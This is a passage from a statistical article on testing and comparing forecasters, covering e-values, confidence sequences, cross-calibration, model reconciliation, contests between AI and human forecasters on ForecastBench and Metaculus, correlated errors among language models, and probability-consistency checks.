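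When the same two forecasters were compared by likelihood, the average lead reached 20 to 1 after only 139 days, because the rival's forecast of 60 percent replaced the 65 percent. Henzi and Ziegel show that this ratio is the best bet against the much stronger claim that the forecaster who says 60 is at least as good on every proper score. Refuting that claim shows only that the other forecaster is better on at least one proper score.

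Late outcomes also complicate the test. If a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain five days later, he makes four more forecasts before he learns the first outcome, so the tester cannot simply multiply all the bets. Henzi and Ziegel split the record into five interleaved series, multiply the bets within each, and average the five products, which weakens the test. In a comparison of two methods for correcting rainfall forecasts at Brussels airport, the five-day forecasts had average Brier scores of 0.161 and 0.171 over about 1,700 days. A Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.0002, while the e-value was only 17.

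### Better on average or better every time

Henzi and Ziegel test the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Choe and Ramdas object that hardly anyone believes this of two unrelated forecasters, so a tester may learn little from refuting it. In their example, forecaster A is slightly better than forecaster B every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful enough test will refute the claim that B is always at least as good as A, even though B is clearly the one to use.

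Two forecasters can have nearly equal average scores even when there is strong evidence that one was not always at least as good as the other. Henzi and Ziegel compared two versions of one rainfall method on next-day forecasts for Brussels. The e-value against the claim that the simpler version was always at least as good was above 100, but the average scores were 0.117 and 0.118, and the p-value for the average difference was 0.07. Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test mainly for comparing a new method with an established one, where the new method should be better at least sometimes.

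Choe and Ramdas test the average score difference instead. Their method, a confidence sequence, puts a band around the running average. With 95 percent probability, the band contains the true average difference at every point in the record, so the tester can check it after each question and stop when it excludes zero. The true difference may change over time, but the score must be bounded, so the log score needs an adjustment.

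If the standard deviation s of the differences is known and they behave like normal draws, the half-width of a 95 percent band after t questions is

s × √((t + ρ) × ln((t + ρ)/(0.0025ρ))) / t,

where ρ is a number that the tester sets in advance to make the band narrowest at the length she expects. For s = 0.092 and ρ = 75, the band after 660 questions is 0.011 on either side of the average, while an ordinary interval has 0.007. To see a given gap, she therefore needs about 2.4 times as many questions. The main version of their method estimates the spread from the data as it goes.

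Choe and Ramdas applied it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with the probabilities implied by betting odds. By the end, the band put the average Brier gap between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in favour of the odds, and the e-value was almost 3,000. It took about 10,000 games, or four seasons, to conclude that the odds were better. If the odds had been exactly right, a gap in the middle of that band would mean that FiveThirtyEight was typically off by 4 percentage points. Giving every team a 50 percent chance scored only 0.007 to 0.011 worse than the odds, so even the odds gave little information about who would win.

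A winner can therefore still be a poor forecaster, and the tester may want to check his calibration separately. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give e-values for this, which also let her stop testing at any time.

### Finding out what the loser knows

A tester can use a score difference to choose between forecasters, but not to determine whether the other forecaster has anything to add. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test would reveal this, but it groups questions by the combination of forecasts they received, and a few hundred questions are too few to fill those groups.

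Strähl and Ziegel replace the profiles with a regression. Their tests are for forecasts of a number, such as next year's inflation, where each forecaster gives probabilities for a range of possible values. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that inflation will be below 1 percent, then 1 percent is his 10 percent mark. Over many forecasts, inflation should fall below his 10 percent mark one time in ten, whatever his rivals forecast. For each of many such levels, the tester fits a model in which the chance of falling below the forecaster's mark may depend on all the forecasters' marks at that level. She then tests whether it does, correcting for the number of levels tested. The result also shows where a forecast goes wrong, for example that it is accurate about low inflation but underestimates the chance of high inflation.

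For yes-or-no questions, the tester can use the same idea with the logarithm of the odds. She fits the model

log odds of the event = a + b × (log odds from the first forecaster) + c × (log odds from the second).

If the first forecaster is cross-calibrated, then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, because the second forecast adds nothing to his. In the earlier case where one forecaster sees the coin on odd days and the other on even days, the true values are a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, because whoever hasn't seen the coin says 50 percent, which has log odds of zero. With these values the model gives the right forecast every day. About 40 days are enough to show that the first forecaster isn't cross-calibrated. On the 20 days when he hasn't seen the coin, including the second forecast raises the log likelihood by a total of 7.4 on average, and a test of c at the 5 percent level requires a gain of 1.9.

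Strähl and Ziegel also show that a forecaster who is cross-calibrated against a rival and himself has a better expected score than that rival on every strictly proper score, so the choice of score doesn't affect their ranking. His lead is the sum of a penalty for the rival's missing information and a penalty for the rival's miscalibration. In the two-coin example, the forecaster who sees the coin leads the overconfident rival, who has a tip, by 0.16 in Brier score. The weakness of the tip accounts for 0.12 of this and the overconfidence for 0.04.

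### Reconciling two models where they disagree

A tester can use two sets of forecasts to correct each other instead of choosing between them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) considers two statistical models that give each person a probability, for example of making an insurance claim within a year. The models may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals, which makes it hard to set those people's premiums.

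1. Find the people on whom the two models differ by more than some margin ε, such as 10 points.
2. Divide them into those for whom the first model gives the higher probability and those for whom the second does.
3. Take the group in which the disagreement shows up most clearly, and compare the share of people who made a claim with each model's average forecast for the group.
4. Shift all of the wrong model's forecasts for that group by the size of its average error.
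5. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on only a small share α of people.

Suppose there are 1,000 customers, and the first model's forecast is more than 10 points higher than the second's for 250 of them. For this group, the first model's average forecast is 55 percent and the second's is 35 percent. If 90 of the 250 make a claim, the frequency is 36 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. The first model's forecasts are then 19 points too high on average, and lowering them by that much reduces its Brier score by 0.25 × 0.19² = 0.009. For the 150 customers where the second model's forecast is higher, the first model might average 30 percent and the second 50 percent, with a frequency of 40 percent. The first model is then 10 points too low and the second 10 points too high, so the tester corrects both.

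The process has to end, because each correction reduces the squared error by a minimum amount. If the models disagree on at least a share α of people, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of everyone. The average forecasts for that group differ by more than ε, so the true frequency is at least ε/2 away from one of them. Correcting that model reduces its Brier score by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

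With α = 10 percent and ε = 10 points, each correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least 0.000125. Two models that each start with a Brier score of 0.2 can therefore have at most 3,200 corrections between them, because Brier scores can't be negative. The correction in the example lowered the score by 72 times the minimum.

The tester has only a sample and must avoid fitting the models to chance patterns in it. Roth and colleagues limit this risk by limiting the number of corrections. The amount of data they need doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, but it does depend on the size of the disagreement (ε) and the share of people it affects (α). By a rough estimate, 500 cases can settle disagreements of 20 points that affect 40 percent of people, while disagreements of 10 points that affect 10 percent need about 8,000.

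The guarantee requires the cases to be independent draws from one population, which a tester of sequential forecasts usually can't assume. It also covers only agreement, and two models that lack the same information may agree from the start. The models will also still differ on some people. Roth and colleagues suggest that these people are few enough for a decision-maker to send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast suits the person better.

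### Whether any economist beats the average

In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) compared the scores of professional forecasters, using monthly forecasts of 14 American economic variables from a Bloomberg survey of hundreds of individuals and firms. They measured accuracy by squared error. Their benchmark was the simple average of the other forecasters' predictions, which anyone with the survey can use.

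Some of the tests by Qu and colleagues involve more than 1,000 comparisons. Even if no forecaster had any advantage over the average, a one-sided 5 percent test would produce about 50 apparent winners in 1,000 comparisons. Qu and colleagues therefore measure the largest lead in standard errors and resample the data to estimate how large the largest lead would be from luck alone. With 1,000 independent comparisons, a forecaster would need a lead of about 3.9 standard errors to pass at the 5 percent level, compared with 1.6 for a single comparison chosen in advance.

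Qu and colleagues looked for three kinds of skill: accuracy on a single variable, accuracy averaged over all the variables, and accuracy across variables in a single period, such as the financial crisis. The last is the hardest to establish, because a forecaster who was right about many variables in one month may have made a single good guess about the economy. Qu and colleagues therefore first removed the effect of factors that move all the variables together.

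Some forecasters did better than the average of their peers' forecasts when compared with it one at a time. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Qu and colleagues found very little evidence that any forecaster could reliably beat that average, either on a single variable or averaged across variables. The best economists did significantly better than a simple statistical forecast from each variable's own past values, so the result does not show that they lack skill. The average is also hard to beat because forecasters' errors partly cancel out.

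The result also does not rule out a small but real advantage. When one forecaster gives 70 percent and the other 60 percent, a threshold of 3.9 standard errors raises the number of questions needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from 660 to about 1,900. A forecaster who makes one forecast a month would need more than 150 years to answer that many.

The same correction applies to bets. In Shafer's example, a scientist puts $1 on each of 20 tests, loses the first 19 and wins $20 on the last. She staked $20 and got $20 back, so she has no evidence.

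A tester with many forecasters can also keep a list of those whom the record has not yet shown to be worse than the rest, instead of naming a winner. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends this idea to records that the tester checks as they grow, using the e-values of Choe and Ramdas, and applies it to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts. Qu and colleagues criticize such lists because they only rank the forecasters against one another. If all the forecasters are bad, the list contains the least bad ones. A tester can reduce this risk by adding the average of all the forecasts and a simple statistical forecast to the comparison.

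## AI forecasters tested against human forecasters

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can search the news, look up past data and give a probability for almost any question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark that compares these systems with skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments between AI programs, or bots, and its professional forecasters, as well as a seasonal Cup that people and bots enter together. In 2025 the best people were ahead on ForecastBench and in the tournaments against bots. By the end of 2026 their lead in both was smaller than the noise, and a bot had won the Cup.

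### ForecastBench and its panel from 2024

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates and public time series, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict, while market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The human forecast is the median of a panel of superforecasters, who answered in mid-2024. It beat the best language model of that time (p < 0.001).

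Superforecasters' lead over AI models has since shrunk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) put the superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted Brier score at 0.081 and named GPT-4.5 as the best model. Some months later, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave the lead as 0.017 and projected that it would vanish in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July 2026 the institute thought the lead had probably vanished already, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

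The best entry in July came from Cassi AI, a company whose program splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested whether each leading entry was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, which was about a quarter of a standard error behind. It was 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all about one standard error behind. The results are too noisy to show that these systems are worse than the superforecasters, but they don't show that the systems are equally good. The institute says that the results fit parity better than outperformance.

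AI systems do better on dataset questions, where looking up a lot of data helps. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. An entry appears there once at least 225 of the questions have resolved. On market questions, which are more often about one-off events, Cassi and an anonymous entrant ranked above the superforecasters for the first time.

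These comparisons depend mostly on the difficulty adjustment, because the superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions. On market questions, each side is in effect compared with the market price, and difficulty is measured by the squared error of that price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the price had an average squared error of 0.10 on the questions of 2024 and 0.07 on those of 2026. If the humans scored 0.083 on their questions and an AI scored 0.053 on its own, both would be 0.017 better than the price, and the leaderboard would show a tie.

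Such a tie means equal skill only if the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. It may have become harder. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, quotes a founder of the forecasting company Preseen who expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon. The adjustment makes AI systems look worse than they are if the price already reflects good AI forecasts, and better than they are if the newer questions come from thinly traded markets.

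The human score covers 521 resolved dataset questions but only 57 resolved market questions. The overall score weights the two types equally, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question. The superforecasters beat the market price by an average of 0.017 on those 57 questions. If the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, close to that of the forecasters who say 70 and 60 percent, the standard error of the average is 0.013.

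Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, has an interest in the result, but anyone can check the facts behind several of its objections to the benchmark. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the panel had to answer a large number of questions under severe time constraints. Developers have since learned what the dataset questions look like and can tune their systems to them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. If ten systems were each truly one standard error worse than the superforecasters, and their luck were independent, there would be about an 82 percent chance that at least one would rank above them.

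A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update objected that it puts AI at a disadvantage by comparing a single system with the median forecast of a human crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. A fairer test would compare a crowd of superforecasters with a crowd of AI systems.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the autumn of 2026. If the panel and the AI systems answer the same questions on the same date, most of these objections will not apply to that round.

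### Metaculus bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs tournaments that are much closer to the comparative tests of 2008. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It combined the ten best bots into one team and the ten Pros into another, usually by taking the median forecast. It chose the bots using only the questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not join the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

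Metaculus's head-to-head score compares the two teams' forecasts at the moment a question closes. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. A negative score means that the Pros did better. The sum of these scores, divided by 100, is the log of the likelihood ratio in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test.

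| Season | Bot team's average score | Is the Pros' lead larger than the noise? |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 (95% interval −28.63 to −11.41) | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 (roughly −7 to 6) | No |

The bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in two 2024 tournaments. The summer 2026 figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* by Ben Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus (Wilson, 2026). It gives a p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' lead, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and the rough interval in the table. The narrowing between 2025 and 2026, at about four standard errors, is well beyond noise, but the change from spring to summer is not.

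In the spring, the bots averaged −2.51 against the Pros on the 63 yes-or-no questions. The total gives odds of about 5 to 1 in the Pros' favour, so a tester who required odds of 20 to 1 would not have named a winner. When the true probability is 70 percent, an informed forecaster gains 8.2 points a question on a rival who says 50 percent and 2.2 points on one who says 60. The spring result is hard to reconcile with a Pro lead of 8.2 points, but it is easily consistent with a lead of 2.2. To confirm a true lead of 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions, or roughly 17 seasons as long as the spring one.

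In the spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the shared questions. In the summer, four Pros did. The bots did better in small teams than individually. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A tester therefore has to fix the team size in advance, so that she can't try several and report the one that happened to do best.

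Metaculus also ran 65 bots of its own, which all used the same simple prompt with different models. In the spring, for the first time, none of them finished in the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus does not claim that the bot won because of this design.

Metaculus (2026) projected in February 2026 that AI systems might overtake the Pros by the middle of 2027. The summer result already has them level, or nearly so. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the claim of parity on ForecastBench, still cited the Pros' leads "by a large margin" in earlier seasons. The two tournaments of 2026 have made that argument out of date.

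### The Metaculus Cup

A season of the Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. A bot won the summer season, which ended on September 5. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his winning bot. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

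Fifty questions are far too few to rank hundreds of entrants. In the spring bot tournament, the ten best bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, and the confidence interval around each average was about 8.5 points wide after nearly 300 questions. After fifty, it would be about 21 points wide, several times the gap between first and tenth place. This is only a rough guide, because the Cup is scored differently. A large field also favours entrants who are somewhat wrong but lucky, as in Aldous's simulated tournament.

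Bots took three of the top five places, which is better evidence than the win, though its strength depends on how many entrants were bots. Liang's bot was also leading Metaculus's AI-only competition at the time, on a separate set of questions, so luck is a less likely explanation for his result.

Even a reliable win would not show that AI beats the best human forecasters. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. In the same summer's tournament, Pros took the top four individual places. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls the Cups "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

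Cup forecasters also do not all make their forecasts at the same time. The winner is whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, so a bot that can check the news every hour has an advantage over a person with a job. This may be useful to someone who wants a forecast kept up to date, but it is not evidence that the bot has better judgment when both forecast on the same day.

### Copied prices and leaked answers

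Metaculus often shows participants the crowd's forecast on its main site after a question has been open for some time. A bot that enters later can start from it, and the calibeating result shows that the bot can improve on that forecast without knowing anything about the events. ForecastBench is more permissive, since entrants may use any tools and added context, and the prices of market questions are public.

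A sensible control for an AI forecaster is a program that only copies the market price. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* includes a similar control in a trial on 400 ForecastBench questions. The control uses the crowd's estimate on market questions and a historical base rate on dataset questions, with no language model. The trial covered some of the strongest systems on the leaderboard, including Cassi's and Grok 4.20, but only the paper's own method beat the control by a statistically significant margin. A system can therefore come close to the superforecasters on this benchmark without having shown that it adds anything to the crowd estimates and base rates that were already available.

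A forecaster who copies the market price also copies the market's mistakes. Good Judgment describes an episode in which market expectations about the Federal Reserve shifted after prominent news while its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the superforecasters were right. An AI that followed the market would have shifted too. This is only one example, and Good Judgment selected it from its own forecasters' record.

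An AI can also have access to the outcome it is asked to forecast. This is rare in live contests, where questions close before the event happens. It is a serious problem in back-tests, where developers run a system on resolved questions and try to restrict it to what was known at the time. The answer may be in the model's training data, or its search tool may return a misdated article or an old page that someone updated later. A Metaculus review of research on AI forecasting lists faulty search dates among the causes of this kind of leakage.

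A small leak of answers can close the gap between the best model and the superforecasters. In the institute's projection, the best model had a Brier score of 0.102, and the superforecasters were ahead at 0.085. If a system that would otherwise score 0.102 learned the answers to one question in six and forecast those with certainty, its score would fall to 0.085.

In a back-test on 400 questions, the trial's method scored 71.0, compared with 70.9 for the superforecasters' median. These figures use ForecastBench's newer scale, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, according to Epoch AI. The superforecasters' score can change even without new forecasts. It was 69.3 on July 6, according to Lightning Rod Labs, a company that competes on the benchmark, although the panel had made no new forecasts since 2024. A tester should compare an AI's score with the human score from the same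 version of the leaderboard.

Back-tests remain useful for developing a system. A developer can wipe the system's memory, change its instructions and run the same questions again, which is impossible with a human forecaster. But repeated runs also let the developer fit the system to old questions, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it will forecast new ones.

None of these contests covers every kind of question. The Cup runs for about four months, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over AI systems when forecasting years ahead. Nobody has been able to test this properly, because competent AI forecasters are too new. Conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime, are another gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025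 that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and by November 2026 the institute was working on a new measurement.

### Combining human and AI forecasts

When human and AI forecasters perform equally well, their forecasts may reflect the same information or different information of about equal value. Combining the forecasts helps distinguish these cases, which matters to anyone deciding whether to keep paying the human forecasters.

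If someone averages two forecasts p and q of an event with outcome y, the squared error of the average is

½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)².

The Brier score of two forecasters' average forecast is the midpoint of their two scores, minus a quarter of their mean squared disagreement. If the two forecasters tie, the average beats both of them unless they always give the same forecast. If they tie and typically differ by 20 points, averaging improves the score by 0.01, which is as large as the expected gap between forecasts of 70 and 60 percent when the true probability is 70 percent.

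The log score behaves similarly, which allows a rough estimate for the spring tournament. The Pros outscored the bots on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger, so the two teams' forecasts clearly differed a good deal. Judging from the spread of the scores, averaging the forecasts would have scored about half a point per question above the midpoint of the two teams' scores. The combined team would then have been about level with the Pros and about one point ahead of the bots. A one-point difference is too small to establish on 99 questions, but it suggests that dropping the people would have lowered the score.

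A mix of human and AI forecasts can beat the AI alone even if the people know nothing that the AI does not. For example, the overconfident forecaster with a tip about the coin says 90 or 10 percent when 70 or 30 would be right. Averaging his forecasts with those of someone who says 50 percent every day gives a Brier score of 0.21, better than his own 0.25. The second person adds no knowledge. Averaging only corrects the first one's overconfidence, which he could have done alone. A tester should therefore correct the AI's calibration before mixing in the human forecasts, or look directly at the profiles, as cross-calibration does.

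The human forecasters in these contests may also already be using AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, and Riviere treats his firm's AI as another professional whose opinion he consults. If Pros work this way, a tournament compares people using AI with AI alone. The Pros' forecasts will also be closer to the AI's, which hides what the Pros know independently. To measure that knowledge, a tester needs forecasts they made without AI.

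### A test to run at home

A reader with a few hundred questions can run a small version of the cross-calibration test.

1. Choose yes-or-no questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet and that will resolve within a few months. Avoid large groups of questions that depend on one event.
2. Collect forecasts from people who have not used AI on these questions, and seal them.
3. Run the AI on the same day, without access to the human forecasts. Keep prediction markets out of its search, or record the market price as a third forecaster.
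4. Decide on the profiles before any question resolves. With so few questions, use wide bands.
5. Count how often the event happened in each profile, and compare this with what each side said.

The table gives made-up results for 300 questions. The AI's forecasts average 25 percent in the first three rows and 75 percent in the last three.

| AI | People | Questions | People's average forecast | Events | Frequency |
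|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | below 20% | 60 | 12% | 7 | 12% |
| 20–30% | 20–30% | 60 | 25% | 14 | 23% |
| 20–30% | above 30% | 60 | 42% | 24 | 40% |
| 70–80% | below 70% | 40 | 58% | 30 | 75% |
| 70–80% | 70–80% | 40 | 75% | 31 | 78% |
| 70–80% | above 80% | 40 | 88% | 29 | 73% |

Taken alone, the AI's forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The event happened on 45 of the 180 questions to which it gave about 25 percent, and on 90 of the 120 to which it gave about 75 percent. The human forecasts split the 180 questions into three groups in which the event happened at very different rates. If 25 percent had been the right forecast for all three groups, differences this large would appear only about one time in 200. So the people could tell which of these unlikely events were more likely, even though the AI had rated them all about the same.

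On the 120 questions where the AI rated the event likely, the human forecasts did not help predict the outcome. The event happened about three times in four whether people said 58 or 88 percent, so the AI's steady forecast of 75 percent was more accurate than their higher and lower ones.

Reporting only the overall scores would have hidden all this. If every forecast equals its group's average, the AI's Brier score is 0.1875 and the people's is 0.1865, which looks like a tie. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.1832. Using the people's forecasts for unlikely events and the AI's for likely ones gives 0.1795, but that rule came from looking at these same questions. It should be written down and tested on the next few hundred questions before anyone relies on it.

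## Whether AI forecasters can test one another

In the contests so far, skilled people have always been available as rivals, and the best AI systems have only recently matched them. If the systems become better forecasters than people, people may not know enough to expose a bad system, in which case the tester will have to use another AI system as the rival.

Results from 2008 give some reason to think AI forecasters can test one another. In Feinberg and Stewart's test, an informed forecaster passes whatever the others do, and the proof doesn't assume that the forecaster is human. The tester looks only at forecasts and outcomes, so she doesn't need to understand how any system arrives at its numbers or guess beforehand which one is informed.

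A system can be useful as a rival even if it knows very little. In the two-coin example, the average lead of a forecaster who saw the coin only one day in four was worth 20 to 1 after 33 days. Building that lead against nine systems that all forecast 50 percent would take him no longer, because the tester doesn't give a forecast more weight when more systems make it.

An AI forecaster can test other AI systems only if it differs from them where they are wrong and puts what it knows into its forecasts. AI systems often make the same errors because many of them learn from much the same text.

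### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 percent on another. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for a tester, who would want the most accurate systems as rivals.

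In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Some of this overlap comes from the questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones right. Each model is then wrong on 30 percent of all questions. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 15 percent of all questions, compared with the 9 percent we would expect if we ignored difficulty. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on a choice of baseline, such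 as whether to account for difficulty. The choice matters less to a tester looking for rivals, since neither model can correct the other on a question that both get wrong.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are effectively one forecaster with some noise.

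That figure exaggerates the problem because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If each event had a 50 percent chance and two forecasters each missed it by 10 points, up or down independently, their errors by this definition would have a correlation of 0.96. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 points on average. With 568 independent questions, luck would rarely shift that average by more than about 4 points. However, the models are now old and had no access to search.

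Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, directly compared newer models' forecasts on 113 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 differed more, as did an open model given extra training on forecasting questions. Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best combination of five forecasts. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50 percent score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

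### What a shared error does to the tests

Suppose two systems both forecast 80 percent on every question, and the true probability is always 50 percent. The likelihood ratio between them stays at 1, but a cross-calibration test rejects both once there are enough outcomes. After 30 questions, the event will have happened about 15 times. If the true probability were 80 percent, the chance of 15 or fewer would be less than 1 in 4,000.

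Ordinary calibration would have caught this error too, so the tester gained nothing from having two systems. If the error averages out, she won't catch it at all. Suppose the true probability is 95 percent on half the questions and 65 percent on the other half. The event then happens 80 percent of the time, so both systems pass.

| True probability | Third system | Likelihood comparison | Cross-calibration |
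|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | None | Even | Fails both |
| 95% or 65% | None | Even | Passes both |
| 95% or 65% | Forecasts 95% or 65% correctly | Third system leads by 20 to 1 after about 39 questions | Fails the first two, passes the third |

As in the contest between forecasts of 60 and 10 percent, one of two bad systems can win clearly, even if their forecasts differ only slightly. If one forecasts 80 percent and the other 78 percent when the true probability is 50 percent, the second's average lead reaches 20 to 1 after about 86 questions.

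Systems that agree on most questions also take longer to compare, because only the questions on which they differ count as evidence.

### Copies of one model

The extreme case of a shared error is a contest between copies of one model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much ten copies are worth. If N forecasters have errors that all correlate with each other by ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

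N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters. A thousand copies are also worth about 1.4, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten copies trading in a simulated market were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2 percent. For models from different families, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2 forecasters and any number of them at most 2.5.

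Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation between copies of a model to the stage of training that teaches it to give answers people prefer. In one model with 70 billion parameters, that stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68 to 78 percent, so a developer would have little reason to skip it. The experiments used quiz questions about common misconceptions, which may inflate the correlations, and most of the models were small. The results may differ for large systems that use search to forecast real events.

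The theorem that uninformed forecasters almost never pass the strict cross-calibration test together may not apply to copies of the same AI model, because it assumes that forecasters randomise separately. Copies can coordinate their draws without exchanging a message, for example if each computes its draw from the wording of the question.

Making the copies draw separately solves only part of the problem, since they still have the same training. It also creates a new problem, because small random differences between ten copies split the record into many profiles with little data in each, as happened when one forecaster announced intervals at random.

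The tester should therefore count all copies of a model as one forecaster, but she may not know which entrants are copies, since a tournament bot's name need not reveal which model it runs. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, though they knew of no public statement linking the two. A tester can run the same check on her entrants before a contest, using questions with known answers. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets consider requiring traders to disclose which model they use.

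### Questions that resolve late or never

The tests above can score a forecast only once its outcome is known. For a forecast about 2050, that will be long after people had to decide which forecaster to trust. A forecast of how crime would change if a city changed its policing can never be scored this way if the city doesn't make the change. Two AI systems can disagree about such questions for decades with no outcome to show which was right.

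The tester can still check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues ask a model related questions separately and check the answers against ten rules of probability. For example, the forecasts that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100 percent. The forecast for A, multiplied by the forecast for B if A happens, must equal the forecast that both happen.

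A forecaster who breaks the rules of probability is sure to lose a likelihood comparison with some rival, whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two parties will win an election, and a system gives each of them 60 percent. Its log score on the two questions will be ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 = −1.427, whichever party wins. A rival who gives each party 50 percent will score 2 × ln 0.5 = −1.386, so the tester knows before the vote that the rival will finish 0.041 ahead. Paleka and colleagues measure a system's inconsistency by the largest lead that a rival could guarantee in this way.

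In the experiments, more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between total inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 on one set of questions and 0.49 on another. The rule about A and B had the highest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. The rule about events and their opposites gave 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, so a tester should not rely on a single rule. The experiments covered only a few models, and better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. A tester can now run the 3,000 checks published with the experiments, on questions that resolve by the end of 2028.

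Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 models that forecast stock returns. The least consistent model was about 100 times as inconsistent as the most consistent one, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by consistency and by Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

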